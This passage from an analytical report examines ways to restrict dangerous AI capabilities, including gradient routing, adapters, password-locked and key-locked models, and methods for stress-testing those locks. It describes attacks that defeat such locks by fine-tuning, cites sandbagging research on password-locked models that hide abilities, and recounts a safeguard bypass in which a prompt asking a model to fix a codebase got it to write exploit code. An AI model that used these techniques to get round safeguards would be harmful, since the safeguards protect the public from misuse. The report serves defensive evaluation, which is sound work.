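These methods are all meant to make the public part useless by itself. A developer that instead wants to release a good model without one dangerous ability has to know which weights hold that ability, and ordinary training does nothing to confine it to particular weights.

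During training, the computer calculates a gradient for each weight, a number that gives the direction and size of the next adjustment. Normally every text can change every weight, so what the model learns about virology gets mixed with everything else it learns. Gradient routing, which Cloud and four colleagues introduced in 2024, prevents this. The developer labels the virology texts and reserves a small group of weights for them. When the model trains on a labeled text, the software sets the gradients of all the other weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.

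After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights from the public version and keeps them in the version for approved users. The two versions share everything else, so the developer doesn't have to train a second model.

The developer could instead leave the virology texts out of the training data, but then approved users would have no virology model either. Filtering also depends on finding every relevant text among billions, and whatever the filter misses is still used to train the public weights. Cloud and colleagues found that routing can concentrate an ability in the reserved weights even when the developer labels only some of the relevant data.

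Anthropic's selective gradient masking, from December 2025, is a version of gradient routing designed to tolerate labeling mistakes. Researchers used it to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-weight model trained on the English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it balanced removing biology knowledge against keeping other knowledge better than data filtering did. Restoring the biology knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU, a common method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

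That ratio overstates the protection, because knowledge removed from a finished model is often very easy to restore. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, cites work by Deeb and Roger showing that many removal methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the removed facts, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other removed facts that the fine-tuning hadn't taught them. If restoring an ability after RMU cost an attacker $100, a sevenfold increase would raise that only to $700.

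A more useful comparison is with a model that was never trained on the material. Deleting weights can't be expected to protect better than that, because an attacker could teach either model virology from textbooks. The better the model already is at general biology, the less training this takes. An attacker might even skip the training and paste the relevant papers into a request. So withholding weights protects an ability well only if the knowledge in them is hard to find elsewhere.

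The evidence for frontier models is thin. A model with 254 million weights can't write exploits or plan laboratory work, so removing Wikipedia's biology from it doesn't show how cleanly a developer could remove a dangerous skill from a model thousands of times as large. Skills that overlap with ordinary programming, such as exploit writing, may also be harder to separate than facts.

### Adapters and experts

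The developer can also train the public model first and add the ability afterward in an adapter, a small add-on set of weights that the system loads only for approved users. El Feghali and colleagues review one such system, AdapterSwap. A hospital using it could have one adapter for patient records and another for payroll, and payroll staff would never use the one for patient records.

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses larger modules. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which a router chooses which of several specialized groups of weights to use for each token. Different organizations can train experts on their own data without sharing it, and whoever runs the model can include or exclude each expert.

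Withholding an adapter gives a stronger guarantee than gradient routing in one respect. If the public part finished training before anyone made the adapter, it can't contain anything from the adapter's private data. But the guarantee covers only that data, not the abilities the data teaches. If the public part learned to write exploits from ordinary code, withholding an adapter trained on more exploits removes only the extra skill the adapter would have added.

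An adapter is also small enough to steal easily. El Feghali and colleagues found that an adapter with about 1% as many weights as the model roughly matched the performance of their own method. For a model with a trillion weights, such an adapter would take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A thief could copy it over a link limited to one megabyte per second in under six hours, and would then have the complete model if the rest is public.

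The developer can avoid sending the adapter to customers by publishing only the base and running the complete model on its own servers for approved users. It can also use the base for its public chat service, so that a jailbreak there would expose only what the base can do. Fable and Mythos lack this second layer of protection because they share all their weights.

Some modules block an ability instead of supplying it. Locket, another system that El Feghali and colleagues discuss, adds an adapter that makes the model refuse certain requests. The public model still contains the ability, so an attacker who has the weights only has to train away the refusal. A developer should check which kind of module it is buying, since vendors could market both kinds as "modular access control".

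### Matching users to risk categories

Wybitul, who helped develop gradient routing, proposes using separate modules to control which users can get which answers. The proposal addresses two problems that Anthropic's gate also faces. The danger of a request can depend on who makes it, and an attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. For example, someone who wants to help a virus avoid the immune system might ask which of its surface features human antibodies recognize, which is also a normal question for a student.

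Wybitul wants the developer to sort answers by subject and check the user's credentials for that subject. Most answers would need no credential. Answers on advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require proof, confirmed by an outside company, that the user belongs to a suitable institution. If the system were confident that an answer belonged to a restricted subject, it would refuse users without the credential and tell them which one they need. In borderline cases it would continue but keep more detailed logs. It would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

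Wybitul suggests starting with an ordinary safety classifier to do the sorting. But a classifier is usually smaller than the model it monitors, so an attacker may find a request, such as an encoded one, that the model can interpret and the classifier can't. Wybitul's longer-term idea is to use gradient routing to train a virology module inside the model, along with a switch that turns the module on when the model needs it. The model couldn't use virology without the switch turning on, so the system could detect that use and stop the answer if the user lacked the right credential.

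Wybitul presents this idea as theoretical and reports no experiments. It works only if the rest of the model can't answer virology questions well. If other weights also hold some of that knowledge, the model could give a dangerous answer without turning on the switch. The developer could reduce the risk from a missed alarm by removing the module for users without credentials. The switch would then only indicate that someone had asked for something the public version can't do well.

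Wybitul leaves several questions open:

- Which subjects should be restricted, and how finely should the developer divide them? The categories have to be fixed before the main training, so adding one later may require new research.
- How much proof is enough? A work email address and a colleague's confirmation are much weaker than Anthropic's current checks for penetration testers.
- How many honest users would the system block by mistake, and would they move to a rival that doesn't check?
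- Will gradient routing work in large language models, where nobody had tested this design?

The policy half of the proposal has held up well. Anthropic's separate permissions for cybersecurity and biology follow much the same plan, but use classifiers instead of modules. Fable's first biology classifier blocked questions about ordinary symptoms, which supports Wybitul's concern about false alarms. A credential solves this problem for a professional virologist, but not for a patient who wants to understand a lab result.

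### Choosing what to keep back

A developer comparing these designs should ask what the missing part contains, how large it is, and what an attacker could use to rebuild it.

| Withheld part | Size | How an attacker might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A check that runs before the model | A few lines of code | Delete the check |
| The secrets behind disguised weights | Tiny compared with the model | Compare the weights with a public relative |
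| The last layer | One layer out of dozens | Train a new layer on the model's answers |
| The most important pieces of selected matrices | A few percent of each matrix | Fine-tune the exposed part, or borrow pieces from a public relative |
| Every stage but one | Most of the model | Collect old stages and spend at least 60% of the original training compute |
| An adapter or expert | About 1% of the model for an adapter | Train another one on similar data |

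The size of the withheld part is, by itself, a poor guide to how hard it is to replace. A 20-gigabyte adapter trained on unpublished laboratory results may be impossible to replace, because the attacker would have to repeat the experiments. An adapter of the same size trained on public textbooks might take a few days to replace. A larger part is usually more expensive to rebuild and takes longer to steal, but the developer also has to do more of the computing itself.

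A removable module is worth trying for a biological capability that depends on scarce data. The developer could publish the base model and run the module only on its own servers. Exploit writing is a much worse candidate, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming, which the public part has to keep. Until someone shows that a large model can lose its exploit-writing skill and still program well, a developer that wants to restrict exploit writing would do better to keep all the weights on its own servers.

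## Locking a capability inside published weights

A developer that withholds part of a model has to store that part, guard it and often run it for every approved user. A capability lock would avoid most of this work, because the developer could publish all the weights and withhold only the secret that unlocks the capability.

Ordinary refusal training can't lock a capability inside published weights. In August 2026, researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI reported that they had defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested (University of Waterloo, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*, 2026). A capability lock faces the same attacker, who has all the weights and can retrain them in private for as long as they like.

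### A password in the prompt

Researchers made the best-known password locks to study how to open them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made models with a known hidden ability so they could study how safety testers could find an ability that a model has but doesn't show.

They trained a strong model to give good answers when a password surrounded the question, and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing. For programming, the strong model was a version of DeepSeek Coder with seven billion weights, and the weak one was Pythia-1B, which has about one billion. They also locked the ability to solve math problems, explain mistakes in code and answer multiple-choice exam questions. A fifth, artificial task let them train tiny models from scratch.

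They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability. The exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns much less from a one-letter answer than from a page of working code.

Examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. If a developer put biology and cybersecurity behind separate passwords, an attacker with examples from only one field could therefore unlock both.

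An attacker without correct answers can use trial and error, rewarding the model whenever it succeeds. This recovered most of the programming ability. It worked much less well for math, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and almost never produced a correct solution to reward. Training on mediocre answers from another model also didn't fully restore the ability. A password lock may therefore hold better for an ability that no attacker can demonstrate or elicit by chance. Exploit writing is a poor candidate for such a lock, since working exploits for old flaws are public and a computer can check whether a new one works.

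In the artificial task, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterward, but the number was still small. Using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training also brought out hidden abilities in models based on Llama 3.3 70B, which has about ten times as many weights. It warns testers that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock, which would make them weak barriers.

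The lock is weak because the model processes the password like any other text, so the weights have to contain the good behavior, the bad behavior and some way of choosing between them based on that text. Fine-tuning only has to change the choice, without teaching the model to program again, and a longer password doesn't make that any harder.

### SudoLM's ten-token key

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), named after the "sudo" command that gives a computer user an administrator's powers, uses the same idea for access control. The key is ten random tokens, which an approved user puts in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a question. The model was trained on pairs of answers. For a question on a locked subject, it learned to prefer a detailed answer if the key was present and a refusal if it wasn't.

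They locked facts about 20 fictional authors and answers to patients' questions from a medical forum. The version based on Llama 3 8B correctly answered or refused 99.8% of the medical test questions. With the key, its medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, slightly better than a model trained on the same material without a lock.

The security test was much too easy to pass. Liu and colleagues tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. But ten tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10^45 keys, so 30 guesses were never likely to find the right one. Liu and colleagues also did not test fine-tuning, the attack that had opened the earlier password locks.

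An attacker might not even need to fine-tune. They could download the original Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already published and which scored 81.2 on the same medical questions, only about 11 points below the locked model with its key. On the invented authors, the original scored only 0.32 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for the locked model with its key. A lock added to a published model can protect, at most, what the developer has added to that model.

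All approved users also share the same key. If one doctor passes it on, the developer has to retrain the model with a new key, and copies of the old model will still accept the old key. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed key is a limitation where credentials need frequent updates.

### Locket's four requirements

Locket was designed for a company that wants to charge separately for features such as math or database programming. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) sets four requirements for a feature lock. The lock should refuse every request for a locked feature, leave the other features working as well as before, resist manipulative prompts and shared credentials, and work for many features and customers at once.

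Locket controls access through the company's server, without a password. The server looks up what the customer has paid for, then attaches a small adapter for each feature the customer isn't allowed to use. Each adapter makes the model refuse one kind of request. To make the refusals harder to defeat, the training software looks for small changes to the model's activations that would make it answer, then trains the adapter to refuse despite them.

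Combining several adapters at first made the model refuse almost everything, sometimes by repeating the word "sorry". He and colleagues fixed this by capping the combined adapter's strength in each layer at that of the strongest single adapter.

| Requirement | Reported result | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse locked features | Refused every ordinary test request | The main tests covered four features |
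| Preserve other features | Lost at most 7 percentage points | In the worst case, math accuracy fell from 28% to 21%, a quarter of its original level |
| Resist attacks | The strongest attack succeeded at most 5% of the time, against up to 97% for a password lock | The password method was not originally designed to resist such attacks |
| Work at scale | One model could lock eight features | Losses stayed within 15% |

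A 5% success rate for unauthorized users is probably acceptable if the locked capability is paid math help, since few people would keep retrying for a free answer, but it is much too high for exploits. If an attacker tries 20 different harmful requests, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

Locket also assumes that customers reach the model only through an API. He et al. acknowledge that an attacker who has the weights can reactivate locked features by fine-tuning. If the developer published the base model and the adapters as separate files, an attacker could leave the adapters off. Locket is therefore a form of access gating and offers very little protection once the weights are public.

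### Moving the secret into the weights

Tiered Language Models, which El Feghali and colleagues introduced in June 2026, are a more serious attempt to lock published weights. The key is a secret list of weights to swap with each other. Anyone can run the model in its public arrangement, and approved users can apply the swaps to get a keyed arrangement with extra abilities.

Suppose a toy model has four weights, 2, 1, 3 and 4. It multiplies its input by the first, adds the second, multiplies by the third and adds the fourth. An input of 10 becomes 20, 21, 63 and finally 67. If the key swaps the second and fourth weights, the order becomes 2, 4, 3 and 1. The same input now becomes 20, 24, 72 and finally 73, even though the model still contains the same four numbers.

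In a real model, the swaps move whole units between layers. Most are neurons, which take in a set of numbers and pass on a result. The rest are attention heads, which let the model draw on earlier words in a text. The key for the model with 180 million weights swaps 878 pairs of neurons and two pairs of attention heads. The movable units contain about 5% of the weights.

An attacker could easily try every single swap in the toy model, because there are only six. If a model has N units of one kind and the key swaps k pairs of them, the number of possible keys is

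M = N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!)

With N = 4 and k = 1, this gives 24 / (2 × 2 × 1) = 6. For the 180-million-weight model, multiplying the counts for neurons and attention heads gives a number with more than 14,000 digits, so trying every key is infeasible.

### Two stages of training

A developer can't add this lock to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, its score on a broad exam fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model has to work with its weights both swapped and unswapped, so the developer has to choose the key before training begins. This method therefore can't lock a dangerous ability that the developer first discovers in safety tests after training.

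In the first stage, both arrangements learn to predict ordinary English text. The loss for each token is

L = −log p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction gives a low loss. The software calculates the loss for the public arrangement, L_pub, and for the keyed arrangement, L_key, then uses them differently for the two groups of weights:

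Gradient for movable weights = ∇L_key

Gradient for all other weights = ½∇L_pub + ½∇L_key

The symbol ∇ means the gradient of the loss that follows it. The public arrangement's loss does not affect updates to the movable weights, so this arrangement learns to depend mainly on the other weights. Later changes to the movable weights should then reduce its performance only slightly.

In the second stage, the developer teaches the keyed arrangement the private ability. Only the movable weights change, and the loss is

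L_total = L_private + βD

L_private is the keyed arrangement's prediction loss on the private data. D measures how far the public arrangement's predictions have drifted from what they were before this stage:

D = Σ p_before × log(p_before / p_now)

The sum covers every possible next token. Suppose the public model originally gave "cat" and "dog" a 50% chance each. If the chances are now 60% and 40%, D is about 0.02. If they are 90% and 10%, D is about 0.51, so it penalizes large changes much more than small ones. El Feghali and colleagues set β to 0.1 and, in most runs, added a small penalty to discourage extreme changes to the movable weights.

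Training both arrangements at every step would roughly double the compute, but updating the keyed one every twentieth step worked nearly as well and added about 5%. The public model also needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model. If these ratios held for a model that costs $100 million to train, the lock would add about $11 million.

### Spanish, instructions and invented people

El Feghali and colleagues trained two models, with 180 million and 650 million weights, and used three harmless abilities in place of dangerous ones. They taught the larger model Spanish using four billion tokens of text. The keyed arrangement got steadily better at predicting Spanish and stayed about as good at English, while the public arrangement did not improve at Spanish.

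They also trained the larger model to follow instructions. On a standard test in which another AI model judges the answers, the keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85% within 500 training steps. The public arrangement ended at about 15%.

The third ability was recalling facts taught to the smaller model about 400 invented people, each with an age, job, hobby and salary. The model recalled all 400 people perfectly in the keyed arrangement and none in the public one.

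The design also allows several levels of access. In another 180-million-weight model, three keys added German, Turkish and Spanish in turn, and each higher level included the languages below it. A developer could use these levels to give some approved users more abilities than others, much as Anthropic does with its tiers.

### Attempts to open the lock

In the first attack test, the attacker had the published weights and the facts about 200 of the invented people, but no key. The attacker fine-tuned the public arrangement on those 200 and then asked about the other 200. Even after 100 passes through the training facts, the model recalled nothing about the others and did no better than a model that had never seen any of the 400.

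In the second test, the attacker had part of the key. El Feghali and colleagues applied 100 random subsets of the correct swaps at each subset size. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply.

This matters because an attacker who could see small improvements might find the swaps one at a time. But the test measured only whether the model produced the right facts, which is a coarse signal. The correct key also makes the model predict ordinary English well, so an attacker might get earlier hints by checking whether English predictions improve with different swaps. El Feghali and colleagues list structured searches for the key among the attacks they have not ruled out.

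The weights did contain a detectable trace of the key. After the private training, many of the movable neurons had smaller weights than their neighbors. A simple program was given the number of units to find and picked those with the smallest weights. About 54% of its picks were correct. It could not identify which units belonged together, so it did not recover the key.

The enormous number of possible keys is less reassuring when there are such clues. A newspaper cryptogram, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, yet people solve it with a pencil by looking for the most common letters. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cryptographic proof that their lock lacks a similar weakness. The lock's design follows Kerckhoffs's principle, but nobody has shown that keeping the swaps secret is enough to protect it.

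### Facts and skills

The test with the invented people resembles the one that Deeb and Roger (2024) used in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to expose knowledge that was hidden instead of removed. The facts left out of the fine-tuning could not be deduced from the others, so any that came back must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger's models recovered most of their omitted facts, but the tiered model recovered none of its own. This is good evidence that its public arrangement is not merely suppressing knowledge it still contains.

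Deeb and Roger found that a removal method may look more robust when tested on facts taught in a separate fine-tuning stage than on facts learned in the original training. The model learned about the invented people in such a stage, so they would probably be a harder test if it had learned about them during its original training.

Another limitation is that the public model had to produce each fact itself. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, found cases where a model got worse at completing sentences with the right fact but still recognized it. They altered two Qwen3 models to suppress geographical facts. After the deepest changes, the models still chose the true answer every time when asked to judge each candidate yes or no. The tiered model's public arrangement should be tested with the same kind of question.

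The larger problem is that the test is weak evidence about skills. Knowing that an invented Alice is a doctor who earns $83,472 does not help anyone guess Bob's salary, but studying 200 working exploits does help with writing another one. Deeb and Roger left skill questions out of one of their datasets to separate recovering old knowledge from learning it again. That difference doesn't matter to an attacker, who can get around the lock if the skill is easy to relearn.

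The table shows roughly what the training would cost, based on the training times that El Feghali and colleagues report and assuming that each of the eight Nvidia H100 chips they used rents for $3 an hour.

| Locked ability | Training time | Approximate cost | Could an attacker get the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 hours | $240 | Yes, the text is public |
| Following instructions | 1.5 hours | $36 | Yes, the dataset is public |
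| Facts about 400 invented people | Half an hour | $12 | Only if the developer leaks it |

An attacker who wants a Spanish-speaking model could therefore ignore the key and train the public arrangement on Spanish for a few hundred dollars. El Feghali and colleagues did not test this attack directly, but there is no obvious reason it would fail. An ordinary model of the same design learned Spanish about as well as the keyed arrangement did, and the public arrangement memorized information about new people as fast as an ordinary model.

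A larger model would cost more to retrain, because the computing needed for each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The same Spanish training on a model with 100 billion weights might cost about $37,000, which an organized criminal group could afford. Larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn, which would lower the cost.

Proud and Fram's work suggests that an attacker might need only a few examples to restore a programming skill that has been removed from a model. They removed much of Qwen3-8B's ability to write working Perl programs while largely preserving its Python and Bash. They got five clean results by changing a single layer. After training on only eight examples, all five models regained at least half of the ability they had lost.

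A tiered model should do better than that, because its public arrangement never learned the locked skill. How much better is an open question, but a developer could find out with a fairly cheap experiment. It could train a tiered model to write Python in public and Perl only with the key, then count the examples an attacker needs to teach the public arrangement Perl. If an ordinary model that never learned Perl needs about as many, the locked training hasn't made Perl easier to recover. Even then, the lock offers very little protection if both models need only 50 examples. Proud and Fram point out that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, since an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch.

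The lock is therefore most promising for information that outsiders don't have, such as a company's records or unpublished laboratory results. If a skill can be learned from public examples, outsiders can train the public model in it without the key, so the lock's value is limited by what that training costs.

### Evidence since June

The researchers' group at McGill University has since published a series of these models, ranging from about 20 million to 650 million weights. The page for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M* includes the secret key alongside the weights, which is harmless because the model has no dangerous ability to protect. With the key, outsiders can compare the two arrangements and look for traces of the swaps. The series also includes a matching model without a key for comparison.

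The largest of these models is no larger than the one from June, so the new series doesn't show whether the method works at the scale of a useful chatbot. As of early December, outside researchers don't appear to have published an attack on the lock or a replication.

Six months without a published attack is weak evidence that a small research project's method is secure, because few people have had a reason to attack it. ArrowCloak, which disguises weights stored on a customer's own device, lasted about a year before other researchers broke it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also cautions against relying too heavily on methods said to survive fine-tuning. That warning is about earlier methods, but El Feghali and colleagues also call for testing theirs against stronger attacks and on larger models before anyone uses it in practice.

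### A key small enough to email

El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key for a model with 100 billion weights could be as small as 266 KiB (kibibytes), about the size of a small photograph. They present this as an advantage, because an adapter with similar abilities would be about 7,000 times as large. But a small key is also easier to steal, and limits on how fast data can leave a building would not protect it. Over a link limited to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 34 minutes to copy the adapter and about a quarter of a second to copy the key.

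The developer could split the key among several custodians. Giving each of two people half of the swaps would be a mistake, even though half a key unlocks nothing in the partial-key test, because each person would have far fewer swaps left to find. Cutting an encryption key in half has the same flaw. Shamir's scheme avoids this problem and works as well for a list of swaps as for any other secret.

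Splitting the key protects it only until an approved user runs the unlocked model on their own machine. That machine needs the whole key, and the user can copy it. Even if the user sees only the rearranged weights, they can recover the key by comparing those weights with the published ones, because the swaps move the numbers without changing their values.

Every user at the same level also has the same key, so nobody can tell from a leaked copy who leaked it. Giving each user a different key would require a separate group of movable weights for each user, and El Feghali and colleagues have tested only three groups in one model.

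The developer could instead keep the key and run the unlocked model on its own servers for approved users. This is much safer, but it leaves little reason to publish the locked ability at all. The developer could put that ability in a removable module and keep the module private, so that the published file would contain no hidden ability for an attacker to unlock. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tested this method in models with up to five billion weights.

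El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding weights goes against open science and prevents outside research. This is a reasonable argument for publishing harmless models, but it is less convincing for a dangerous ability, because researchers without the key couldn't see that ability working even if they had the weights.

### A lock that nobody can change

A developer can cancel a leaked password for a hosted service within minutes, but can't cancel a leaked key to a published model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the key at any time without contacting the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* makes a similar point about safety training, whose removal is irreversible once the weights are public.

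The developer also can't change the key for copies it has already released. It could train another model with a different key, but this would mean repeating the expensive first stage, and the old key would still unlock the old model. Asking approved users to delete the key would help only if all of them complied and nobody had already copied it.

A leak is therefore much more serious here than in a trusted access program. Suppose 100 users have the key, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 63% in the first year and more than 99% over five years. On a hosted service, each leak might give an outsider a few days of access before the developer notices, but here the first leak gives permanent access to everyone who has the weights.

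Attackers can also store the published model and wait. If someone finds a way in 2029 to recover the swaps from the weights, it will work on every copy downloaded in 2026. A developer can fix a weakness in its safety classifiers overnight, but it can't fix copies of the model that others have already downloaded.

How much this matters depends on how long the ability stays dangerous. Open-weight models have recently caught up with restricted models' cybersecurity skills in about four to seven months. A leak after that would give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Instructions for making a dangerous virus could stay dangerous for decades, so a lock on that knowledge in published weights would have to withstand every leak and new attack for that long.

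## Checking whether a separation is a control or a change of label

A developer can't fix a gate on weights that people have already downloaded, so it has to find the weaknesses before release. A gate on a hosted model is easier to fix, but the developer still needs to know whether it makes an attacker do anything difficult. A gate that changes only names, paperwork or legal status is a change of label.

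### Three scores to compare

The tester starts with a set of tasks that represent the locked capability, such as turning 100 known browser flaws into working exploits. Three systems attempt the same tasks: the model with its key or privileged credential, the public part alone, and the best model that anyone can get without vetting. The gap that the key protects is

G = S_key − max(S_public, S_free)

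where each S is the percentage of tasks that a system completes. The table shows three invented cases.

| With the key | Public part | Best free model | Gap | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 20% | 60 points | The key protects a real advantage, so further testing is worthwhile |
| 80% | 5% | 78% | 2 points | An attacker can use the free model instead |
| 80% | 70% | 20% | 10 points | The public part already has most of the ability |

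All three systems need the same tools, time and number of attempts. The score with the key also shows whether the test works. If the model fails even with the key, the tasks are too hard or the testers are using the model badly, and a failure without the key is not evidence that the control works.

If the public part fails all 100 tasks, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate above 0.3% would take about 1,000 tasks.

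OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. The further-trained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added little to what existing open-weight models could do. This is a much better test than asking the released model for something harmful and counting its refusals, because an attacker with the weights can do the extra training too.

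### More access at each stage

The testers then try to recover the locked capability, with more access at each stage.

| Stage | What the testers receive | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | An ordinary account, a description of the safeguards, and relevant documents to paste in | Hours, requests, and accounts lost to monitoring |
| Fine-tuning | Any training service that customers can use | Examples and money |
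| Weights | The published weights, or a copy of a hosted model's weights to simulate theft | Chip time, examples and skilled labor |
| Part of the key | Too few shares, an expired credential, or some of a secret list of swaps | The score with each fraction of the key |

At each stage, the share of the ability that the testers have recovered is

R = (S_attack − S_public) / (S_key − S_public)

In the first invented case, an attack that raises the public part's score from 5% to 50% recovers 45 of the 75 missing points, or 60%. The developer should choose in advance how much recovery counts as a failure. A limit of half might be reasonable for a paid feature, but a much lower limit makes sense for exploits, since one working exploit can be enough for a crime.

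Suppose testers spend $150,000 on prompting without reaching the limit, but reach it for $5,000 through the fine-tuning service and for $300 with the weights. If ordinary customers can use the fine-tuning service, they can get past the barrier for at most $5,000, even though it resisted prompting. If the weights are public, anyone can get past it for at most $300.

The testers should also give the free model the same training. If $300 raises both models to 50%, the locked weights gave the attacker no advantage. If the free model needs $30,000 to reach 50%, the locked weights contained something valuable that the lock failed to protect.

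For a hosted model, the weights stage removes the classifiers by definition, so it tests only the model's trained refusals. It is still useful because it shows how much protection depends on preventing theft of the weights.

### Setting a realistic budget

In the smallest published attacks, Greenblatt and colleagues often unlocked a password-locked model with one example, and Proud and Fram restored much of a removed programming skill with eight. A developer should run tests of this size first, since they can be done in an afternoon.

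Testers also have to try different settings, because a lock that survives one training run may have done so by chance. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* showed that some defenses failed after changes as small as reordering the training examples. TamperBench, an evaluation suite from 2026, runs nine kinds of tampering and searches for the most effective settings for each one on each model.

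*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. The researchers removed texts about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to teach the finished models that material. The models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. However, they could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt, so testers need to supply documents even at the first stage.

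Training on 300 million tokens would cost only about $190 at the price of El Feghali and colleagues' Spanish run. A gang with $100,000 could afford more than 500 times as much. Testers should therefore base the training budget on what the attacker could spend, because the amounts in earlier papers mostly reflect what a university group could spend.

Skilled labor usually costs more than chips. At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, three engineers cost $72,000 for a month. That would leave the gang $28,000 for computing, enough for nearly 150 runs of the size used in *Deep Ignorance* on a model with 6.9 billion weights, or about ten on a model with 100 billion. This is a reasonable budget for testing a claim about an organized criminal group. No affordable test can imitate a state, so a developer worried about states should concentrate on preventing them from getting the weights.

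### Drills for keys, credentials and copies

The people and machines guarding a model's key can fail even if the model passes every test. To test a 3-of-5 key, the developer can ask two custodians to try to load the model using whatever access their jobs give them. If the cryptography is sound, their two shares will be useless, but they may find a way around it. For example, a server might have standing permission to unwrap the key, or one of the custodians might be able to change the approval software. A third custodian can then join them with a share from before the shares were last replaced, and that attempt should also fail.

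The developer can test revocation by starting a long job on a vetted test account and then withdrawing the account's access. It should record when new requests fail and when the job stops, because some systems check permission only when a job starts. The test should also cover contractors' accounts and every cloud company that resells the model.

Finding unencrypted copies is harder. A search for files with exactly the same contents will miss a copy that someone has compressed or converted to another format. The developer can send out two teams that search independently and compare their lists. Suppose the first team finds 12 copies, the second finds 10, and eight appear on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's copies, so its ten are probably about two-thirds of the total:

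N ≈ (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

Together the teams found 14 copies, so about one is probably still missing. More may be missing, because a copy an employee has deliberately hidden is harder for both teams to find.

### Five signs of a mere label

One sign that a separation is only a change of label is that the same party holds both the locked thing and its key. The film on a DVD was encrypted, but every player needed a key to show it, so the customer had both. In 1999, programmers got a key from a software player that protected it badly, and soon anyone could download a program that decrypted discs. A customer who runs an encrypted model at home also has both the model and its key, unless the hardware can hide the key from its owner.

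A readable copy outside the barrier is another sign that a separation is only a change of label. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, an early language model, only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. The application process controlled who could download the weights from Meta, but every approved researcher received a readable file that they could copy.

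A barrier can be pointless even if nobody finds the key, because a little retraining may remove it or people may have a free alternative. Retraining on one example was enough to open the password locks, and the Fable 5 bypass in June 2026 is a good example of a free alternative making a barrier pointless.

The remaining sign is a key that too many people know or anyone could guess. The most famous example, from the Cold War, is disputed. Blair (2015), a nuclear security researcher and former launch officer, wrote that before 1977 the panel that unlocked Minuteman missiles had to show 00000000 before the crew turned their launch keys. An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, but that doesn't add protection if every crew knows the right one.

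The Air Force told Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). This could be literally true if it refers only to real launches, but it is hard to reconcile with the documents Blair cites.

A 1973 technical manual gives eight zeros as the panel's normal setting. That is weak evidence by itself, because a combination lock can also sit at zero when it isn't in use. The launch checklist is better evidence, because it has a step for turning a switch that sends the code but no step for entering one. By 1978, after the Air Force had replaced the panels, the checklist did include a step for entering the code.

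Blair also quotes a 1977 official history, according to which the Air Force wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty. To make this safe, it planned to remove the enabling code from the launch center and send it only with a launch order. The history doesn't give the code, but the plan shows that the code had been in the launch center. So even if the Air Force is right about the zeros, the crews had both the missile controls and the code that was supposed to restrain them. The requirement that two people turn keys was still a real barrier, but the code added very little to it.

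According to Nextgov, Blair believed that the Air Force chose the zeros because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one. An AI developer could make the same choice just because its engineers are tired of waiting for approvals. The custody drills should therefore include an urgent request, since people are most tempted to use a shortcut then.

### The June 2026 suspension

The government order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after their release. It barred foreign nationals from access, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

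The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its statement, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

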